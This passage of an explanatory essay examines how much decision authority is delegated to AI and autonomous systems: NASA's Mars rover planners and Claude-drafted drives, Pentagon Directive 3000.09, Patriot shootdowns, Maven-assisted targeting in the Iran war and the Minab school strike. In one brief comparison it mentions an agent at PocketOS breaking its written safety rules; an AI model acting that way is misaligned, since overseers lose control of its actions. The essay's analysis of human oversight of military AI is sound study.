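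JPL also moved slowly. Development began in 2016, and the main tests started only after about 500 Martian days of conventional operations, which gave engineers real plans to rerun in simulation with the new software. Parjan and Gaines report that the first release passed tests for 154 requirements. That release could only save energy for later days, and the next was to let the rover use the saved energy for optional activities.

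*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run the rover for over 700 Martian days and carried out more than 12,000 activities, revising its schedule about 16 times a day. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report much less idle time. They helped build the system, so they are not neutral, but two years of daily use are much better evidence than Remote Agent's few days.

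A separate program, AutoNav, steers the rover. It photographs the ground as the rover moves, maps the hazards and picks a path between waypoints that people have chosen. Perseverance has covered more than 90% of its distance this way, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The rover set the record for total distance driven off Earth, 45.22 kilometres, on 11 October 2026.

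### The drives that Claude planned

AutoNav can't see far ahead, so people have to choose the waypoints, which is slow. In December 2025 JPL tried giving this job to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of rover driving. Claude then studied orbital images, built a route out of ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

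Claude did all of this on Earth, and people checked it before any of it took effect. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and any hazards. Human drivers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides, and the drivers divided that stretch of the route more finely than Claude had.

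Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that Claude created the route without input from human route planners. That can only be true of the draft. It also says that Claude used the same images as human planners, but Anthropic says that Claude did not have the ground-level images. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, but its account is more modest on both points.

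On Board Planner has more planning authority than Claude had, though Claude is a far more general system. The planner changes the rover's schedule on Mars with nobody available to approve the change. Claude only proposed a plan, which JPL had time to reject, so its role was decision support. Two checked drives show that Claude can draft a route that experts accept with small edits, but they are little evidence of how it would perform unchecked. The engineers expect Claude to halve planning time, but a run of good drafts could also make the drivers who review them more prone to automation bias.

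### Why the exception was acceptable

NASA wanted onboard planning because of the signal delay, but several other features of space missions did more to justify the risk of using it.

Remote Agent had narrow goals, and engineers had listed its available actions in advance. Developers can also set fixed operating limits for agents in laboratories on Earth, but a spacecraft contains no passwords to other people's systems that an agent might find. If Remote Agent had wrecked Deep Space 1, NASA would have lost its own probe and nobody would have been hurt.

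Stopping was also safe most of the time. A parked rover or a probe coasting between planets can wait for instructions, but a probe that pauses while braking into orbit may fly past the planet. Bernard and colleagues thought their planner was too slow for situations that needed a response within seconds or a few minutes. They tested it while their probe was cruising, when a frozen plan caused little more than a delay.

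The main argument against delegating was that a failure could be expensive and impossible to repair. Chien calls Perseverance a multi-billion-dollar, one-of-a-kind asset, and nobody can go to Mars to fix it. A safe mode can stop a rover from doing further damage but can't free it from sand. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out, although human drivers had planned its routes.

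## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its exceptions

NASA can lose a rover to a planning error on Mars, but a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill people, and enemies will try to trick it into making that mistake. The US armed forces nevertheless have some weapons that can pick their own targets. The Pentagon's main rule for them is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

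The directive is an internal Pentagon policy on how the department must test autonomous weapons and which of them need approval from senior officials. It neither bans these weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does one or the other. Because it isn't a law, the department can rewrite it.

The 2023 revision changed little of substance. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. The department's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the core as unchanged.

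### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Sometimes nothing, as with a missile that homes in by itself |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the attack |
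| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find possible targets and show them to the operator, rank the targets the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. It has some freedom to act and replan, but it may not choose what to attack.

If an operator sends drones to destroy a particular column of tanks, the drones are semi-autonomous under the directive, because the column is a "specific target group". If the operator instead tells them to destroy any tank of a certain model, they are autonomous, because a model is only a type of target.

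Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a tank column 20 minutes before drones are launched at it, and the column scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the column, the Pentagon's directive doesn't settle whether they are still carrying out the operator's choice of target or making their own.

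A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. The Altius drone, made by the defence company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, so in practice it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders from using a weapon outside its approved category without fresh approval. This is less secure than building the weapon so that it physically cannot fire without an operator's approval, because a unit under fire might break the rule, much as the agent at PocketOS broke its written safety rules.

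### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the appropriate level. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately open because the right level varies with the situation. A commander might exercise judgment by activating a weapon in one area for one hour, without anyone having to approve each shot.

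Pentagon officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a human in the loop.

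The directive's wording is loose for a good reason. If a person had to approve each interception separately, a ship facing twenty incoming missiles could sink. But the loose wording also means that two officials could disagree completely about how much human control a weapon needs and both be following the directive.

The rule also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its displays must show clearly what it is doing, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they must check that its safety features still work. If the weapon uses AI, they must also show that they can reprogram it quickly.

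Realistic testing is probably the hardest of these to achieve. Remote Agent ran into trouble in space because of a timing fault that had been harmless in thousands of runs on the ground, and nobody was trying to make it fail. The directive allows for some failures. By minimising them, the U.S. Department of Defense means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

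### The senior reviews and the exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

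Before development, reviewers examine the weapon's design, the test plans, the risk to anyone or anything that is not a target, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check whether the tests, training and safeguards achieved what was planned, and whether lawyers have completed a full review. The weapon must go through both reviews again if there is a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings, or to the countermeasures it is likely to face.

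These officials approve a type of weapon and a way of using it, perhaps years before anyone fires it, but they don't approve the plan for any particular attack. This procedure formalises the shift of authority towards designers and authorisers that Annett and Giordano describe.

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
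2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers. These weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disrupting electronics.

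The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships is the easiest to justify, because people may die if the weapon waits for approval and the weapon's task is narrow. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify, because it doesn't require the attack to be fast or large and there is no crew to save. A robotic boat that fires at what its software identifies as an enemy drone could qualify, even though a misidentified target might have people aboard.

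Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements and the human judgment standard, and the department must record its reasons for each exemption before development and again before fielding. Other systems fall outside the directive, including cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only drafts attack plans seems to belong in that last group, which matters for projects such as Agent Network, the Pentagon's effort to use AI agents in military planning and targeting.

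In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, but the general testing requirements still apply. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days after issuing a waiver, identifying the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

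In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The armed services may have held back from proposing weapons that would need it, or the exemptions may have been wide enough to cover everything they wanted.

Public evidence since then doesn't show whether the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that it has and no known official statement that it hasn't. Congress has required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons since the fiscal 2025 defence law, so lawmakers may know more than the public.

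### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows what can go wrong with an exempt weapon. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches by itself unless an operator stops it. Because of its automatic mode, the Patriot does not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but it does qualify for the exemption for defense against fast attacks when it defends a base under supervision.

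On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The board thought the software would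 probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were.

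The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that the air defence systems had not shared a common picture of the airspace. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and noted that crews had learned to trust the software.

The board also pointed to the large amount of friendly traffic. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriots were defending, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile. If every flight had passed a Patriot once, and the software had classified friendly aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time, it would still have mistaken about four for threats. Actual flights were not exposed so evenly, but even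 a very accurate system can endanger its own side when friendly aircraft so greatly outnumber enemy missiles.

Keeping a human in the loop did not save the Tornado, because the crew who approved the launch got nearly all their information about the target from the software that had misidentified it. People were also supervising the Patriot that hit the F/A-18, but they did not realise what their order would trigger. The rule that exempt weapons may select only materiel would not have prevented these strikes, because the software misidentified both aircraft as missiles.

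The shootdowns are a stronger argument for specific fixes than for ending the exemption. Those fixes include working transponders, shared radar data, narrower criteria for threats and training on false alarms. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, and waiting for better information could have led to deaths on the ground. The officials who wrote the directive in 2012 knew this history and still exempted weapons like the Patriot from the senior reviews. The directive's requirements for displays, training and realistic testing address much of what the investigators criticised.

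### The 2026 order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

The memorandum argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with needless bureaucracy while rivals built autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months and that the United States has to be able to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to the battlefield. His point is a good reason to review the directive often but a weaker reason to drop particular tests, because American weapons don't become more reliable when a rival fields unreliable ones.

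The memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to drop any of these exceptions. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Having a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable AI the military depends on. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons has made that issue more pressing.

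Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the short deadline and to the instruction to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or local civilians. After such an attack, a host country might withdraw the right to use its bases or airspace. An adversary could therefore try to cause such an attack by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too hastily.

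The letter asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter the week after it was sent. The friendly-fire question is reasonable given the Patriot's record of failures, which no enemy set out to cause.

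Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text already allows for new technology and that the military can be trusted to put reliability first. Commanders have strong reason to avoid weapons that hit their own side, but they had the same reason in 2003, and the Patriot's faults were not found in time.

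The deadline passed without a public revision. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of a Washington Post article, reported that the government had still not published a new version in late September. None appears to have been published since, so the 2023 directive is the latest public version as of early December. The Pentagon may have adopted changes without releasing them.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

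The Pentagon is reorganising itself to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

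Creating a full combatant command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and keep adapting them.

Most of that doesn't conflict with Directive 3000.09, because remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones need no senior review. But if a drone does need senior review and engineers rewrite its targeting software every few weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, some of those changes could be substantial enough to require both reviews again. The Pentagon would then have to slow the updates, issue waivers or loosen the rule.

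### Proposals in Congress

Congress could put parts of the directive into law, so that the Pentagon could not revise them alone. In the summer of 2026, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules are part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027.

According to NOTUS, the Senate's version would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. The bill would also bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using it to track people in the United States because they belong to constitutionally protected groups.

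The bill's provision on planning would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", extending the directive's standard from weapons to planning software. But the bill doesn't specify what that judgment must involve, so it would keep the directive's vagueness. An officer who skims an AI-written plan and approves it in ten seconds might meet the standard.

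Horowitz sees the bill as a chance for Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about force. In June, the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The House drafts its own version, and Congress often settles the final text only in December. The Senate's provisions are not binding unless both chambers pass them and they become law.

### The United Nations talks

Other governments have spent more than a decade discussing international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. An expert group finished three years of work on a text about autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as significantly watered down, but also reports record support for negotiating binding rules.

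American and Russian diplomats pushed for large cuts on the last day, according to the Washington Post article that 谭 summarises. They removed requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets AI has identified before an attack. Several of these requirements resemble provisions in the Pentagon's directive.

The cuts may preview the revised directive, but they could also reflect opposition to binding international rules. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to such rules, and a government can follow a safeguard at home while refusing to make it an international obligation. The revised directive would show which explanation is right, but it is missing.

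The treaty's members met again for a review conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which wanted voluntary norms, and Russia, which maintained that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

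Instead, the conference told the expert group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". That phrase is as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's, so a treaty would need to define how much control is enough. Any member can block a binding text when drafting ends, under the consensus rule.

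## AI agents in military planning and targeting

Rules on autonomous weapons, whether in the Pentagon's directive or a future treaty, do little to restrain software that plans an attack but leaves the firing to people. Such software proposes targets, routes and courses of action (alternative plans for reaching an objective), and a commander decides which to carry out. It counts as decision support because it formally has only the power to propose.

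Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from moving supplies across a river. The software offers three courses of action: bomb the bridge, block the road beyond it, or strike the depot where the trucks load. The commander chooses the depot. By then the software has discarded other options, ranked these three, and relied on a database to identify the building as a depot. If the database is wrong, the commander's approval does not correct the error.

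### From intelligence feed to approved strike

The main American system for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines data and suggests attacks. Together with the usual military checks, the process looks roughly like this:

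1. Satellites, drones and other sensors send data to the system.
2. Maven combines the data into a common operating picture, a shared map of friendly and enemy forces.
3. Software marks possible targets, and analysts compare them with what intelligence databases hold about each site.
4. Maven helps to rank the targets by priority.
5. It identifies the unit best placed to attack and suggests courses of action and munitions.
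6. Staff officers and lawyers check the proposal, including the likely harm to civilians.
7. A commander approves, changes or rejects it.

A language model can help with parts of military planning and targeting, but it doesn't run the whole process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as one part of Maven, a much larger system that Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, used against Iran. The Pentagon has since moved to take Claude out of Maven. The article cites Anthony King's book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), which argues that military AI is best understood through the organisation around it. This seems right for targeting, because how much control a commander has depends largely on what other people checked earlier.

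Some of those checks happen years before a war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build long target lists for possible conflicts. A mistake in such a list can remain until a commander needs targets quickly.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired Scale AI to lead a planning project called Thunderforge. The project's AI agents were meant to help staff in the Indo-Pacific and European commands draft courses of action and test them in simulations, under human oversight. Thunderforge focused more on planning campaigns than on individual strikes.

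Agent Network goes further into targeting. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now prefers to call itself, announced the project in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on Palantir's work and uses software from Lumbra, a smaller company, to coordinate the agents.

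The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But Directive 3000.09 uses "select" in a narrow sense and lets even a semi-autonomous weapon find possible targets. An agent that found a building, put it at the top of a list and recommended a missile would arguably not have selected it if a commander approved the target. The Pentagon's statement can therefore be true even if agents do most of what an ordinary reader would call selecting.

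The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January defines Agent Network more broadly, as AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Agents could assist with execution by passing approved orders to units and tracking what happens, which would be consistent with the later assurance. But the phrase could also cover agents that start an attack, and the strategy does not rule that out.

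The two documents also differ on testing. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing of Agent Network, but in the strategy Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove where those steps slow deployment. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not set by law. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". JPL worked for about seven years before it let On Board Planner schedule a rover's day. Wartime needs are more urgent than a rover's, but a month leaves little time to find out how a new model fails.

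### Why commanders want faster planning

If a strike takes too long to plan, a mobile missile launcher may move before the staff finishes and go on to fire at more people. Semafor reports that Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes.

Maven also lets fewer people do the same targeting work. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would help a headquarters that is short of trained people.

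The war with Iran tested Maven at scale. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and presents AI as a way to make better and faster decisions. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

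AI's speed in targeting is well documented, but the evidence that it improves decisions is much weaker. A program can compare every proposed target with a list of protected sites, so it should catch some mistakes that a tired officer would miss. But *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Project Maven's introduction made strikes more accurate or reduced civilian harm. The investigation, carried out with the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early use of the technology in Somalia. It doesn't prove that AI caused the rise in deaths, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, and that could explain some or all of the rise.

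More strikes may not win a war either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Harper quotes Stanley as acknowledging that the department is very good at tactical uses of data but not at connecting them to the supplies a long war needs. In this respect Maven resembles any agent with a narrow goal. It can propose good ways to destroy targets, but a person has to ask whether destroying them helps win the war.

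### The false report about a Chinese ship

Earlier in 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials found the error and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the account from a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

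That last judgment is one person's opinion, and little about the incident is public. Central Command did not immediately comment, and CNN did not report what the ship was actually carrying. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake, and that nobody has explained how they discovered it.

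If the account is accurate, the chatbot had no planning authority. An analyst wrote the report and other people planned the boarding, so humans were in the loop at every stage. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. A commander who receives a finished report may not know that its central claim began as a chatbot's guess.

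The incident can also be read as a success, since somebody checked the claim and the boarding did not happen. But it is a poor guide to how often such errors get through, because errors that nobody catches are not reported as near misses.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

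Physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school that day, and photographs of fragments that experts judged consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but investigators and courts still need to test that finding.

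The school building was once part of a base used by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times (2026) found from images that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 and that nearby watchtowers were gone. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as military. Several news organisations, all citing unnamed officials, report that outdated data led to the strike.

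Reports disagree about why nobody caught the outdated intelligence before the Minab school strike. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Bloomberg's sources blamed excessive reliance on AI, among other causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

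Both accounts could be true, since a commander might have overridden a warning in one system while a junior analyst waited for a warning in another. But they call for different remedies. Better software might have prevented the strike if Maven gave no warning. If commanders saw warnings and went ahead anyway, they would probably have overridden another one too.

It is also unclear whether anyone did a further check. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, describes an optional vetting step. According to the article, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether that review included the step. Air Force Times reported that members of Congress asked in March whether a person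 had verified the target.

Maven's role is the least certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Semafor's sources blame people who missed changes in satellite images, and think AI would have been unlikely to make that error. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, though he was not speaking as an investigator. These accounts may be largely compatible. People could have left a school listed as a naval base in the database, Maven could have recommended it as a target based on that entry, and a commander could have approved the recommendation.

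The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, but Central Command kept it, and it was still unpublished in late October. Cohen's sources say only a handful of officers could see what service members had told investigators, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. They also say that by early July leaders had not ordered the usual final review of the intelligence. A US official disputed that this was improper and told Cohen the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review.

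### How people judge advice from AI

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance on advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves, and whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

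If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them worse at overseeing it than no introduction. Maven gained about 50,000 users in under nine months, so many of them probably know only a little about AI. However, the participants were ordinary adults whose mistakes would not kill anyone. Training and real stakes could make officers more careful, while fatigue and pressure from superiors could make them less careful.

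Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and reported in *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2023) that they did not automatically trust AI. Their trust varied with how the military would use a system and whether people would oversee it.

Distrust may not stop people from using a system, though. In surveys of the American public, Kreps, Lushenko and colleagues (2023) found a "trust paradox": support for using AI in fields such as armed drones and police surveillance could exceed trust in it, partly because people feared missing out or expected gains in efficiency. Officers may have the same reasons to use AI, and may also be under pressure from superiors to produce targets quickly. A survey of officers' doubts therefore can't show whether they will act on them.

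### Time and independent information

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected members of Hamas for attack in Gaza. According to the magazine, they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, although the system's error rate was as high as 10%. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

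On the first day of the Iran war, US and Israeli forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. No single commander could have examined each one properly in that time, but 21 people could spend ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Armed forces can make time for review by assigning more people or by reviewing targets before the war starts. They lose some of the staff reductions that make Maven attractive, but they can still plan quickly.

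More reviewers help only if they can check targets against a source other than the one used to choose them. Suppose 13 of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, or one in 1,000, were mistakes. Reviewers who looked at fresh images and caught nine in ten mistakes would let about one through. Reviewers who looked up each site in the outdated database used to choose the targets could let all 13 through, however long they took. The crew that fired on the British Tornado in 2003 had no independent source to check their radar screen against, and a commander approving a list of targets from Maven can lack one too.

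Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for updating old targets before a strike. Public images are the most useful addition because they can contradict the military's own records, as they had for years in Minab.

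Maven still can't correct the main intelligence databases, so an analyst who sees a warning has to get the entry changed elsewhere. The new warnings could also encourage the overreliance that Bloomberg's sources described, because staff who see Maven flag some old intelligence have less reason to look for what it misses.

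## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Armed forces let software recommend thousands of conventional targets, but no government has announced that it will let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and some have promised not to. This is the firmest refusal to give AI authority, but it covers the decision to launch and little of the software that might influence that decision.

### What the United States and China have agreed

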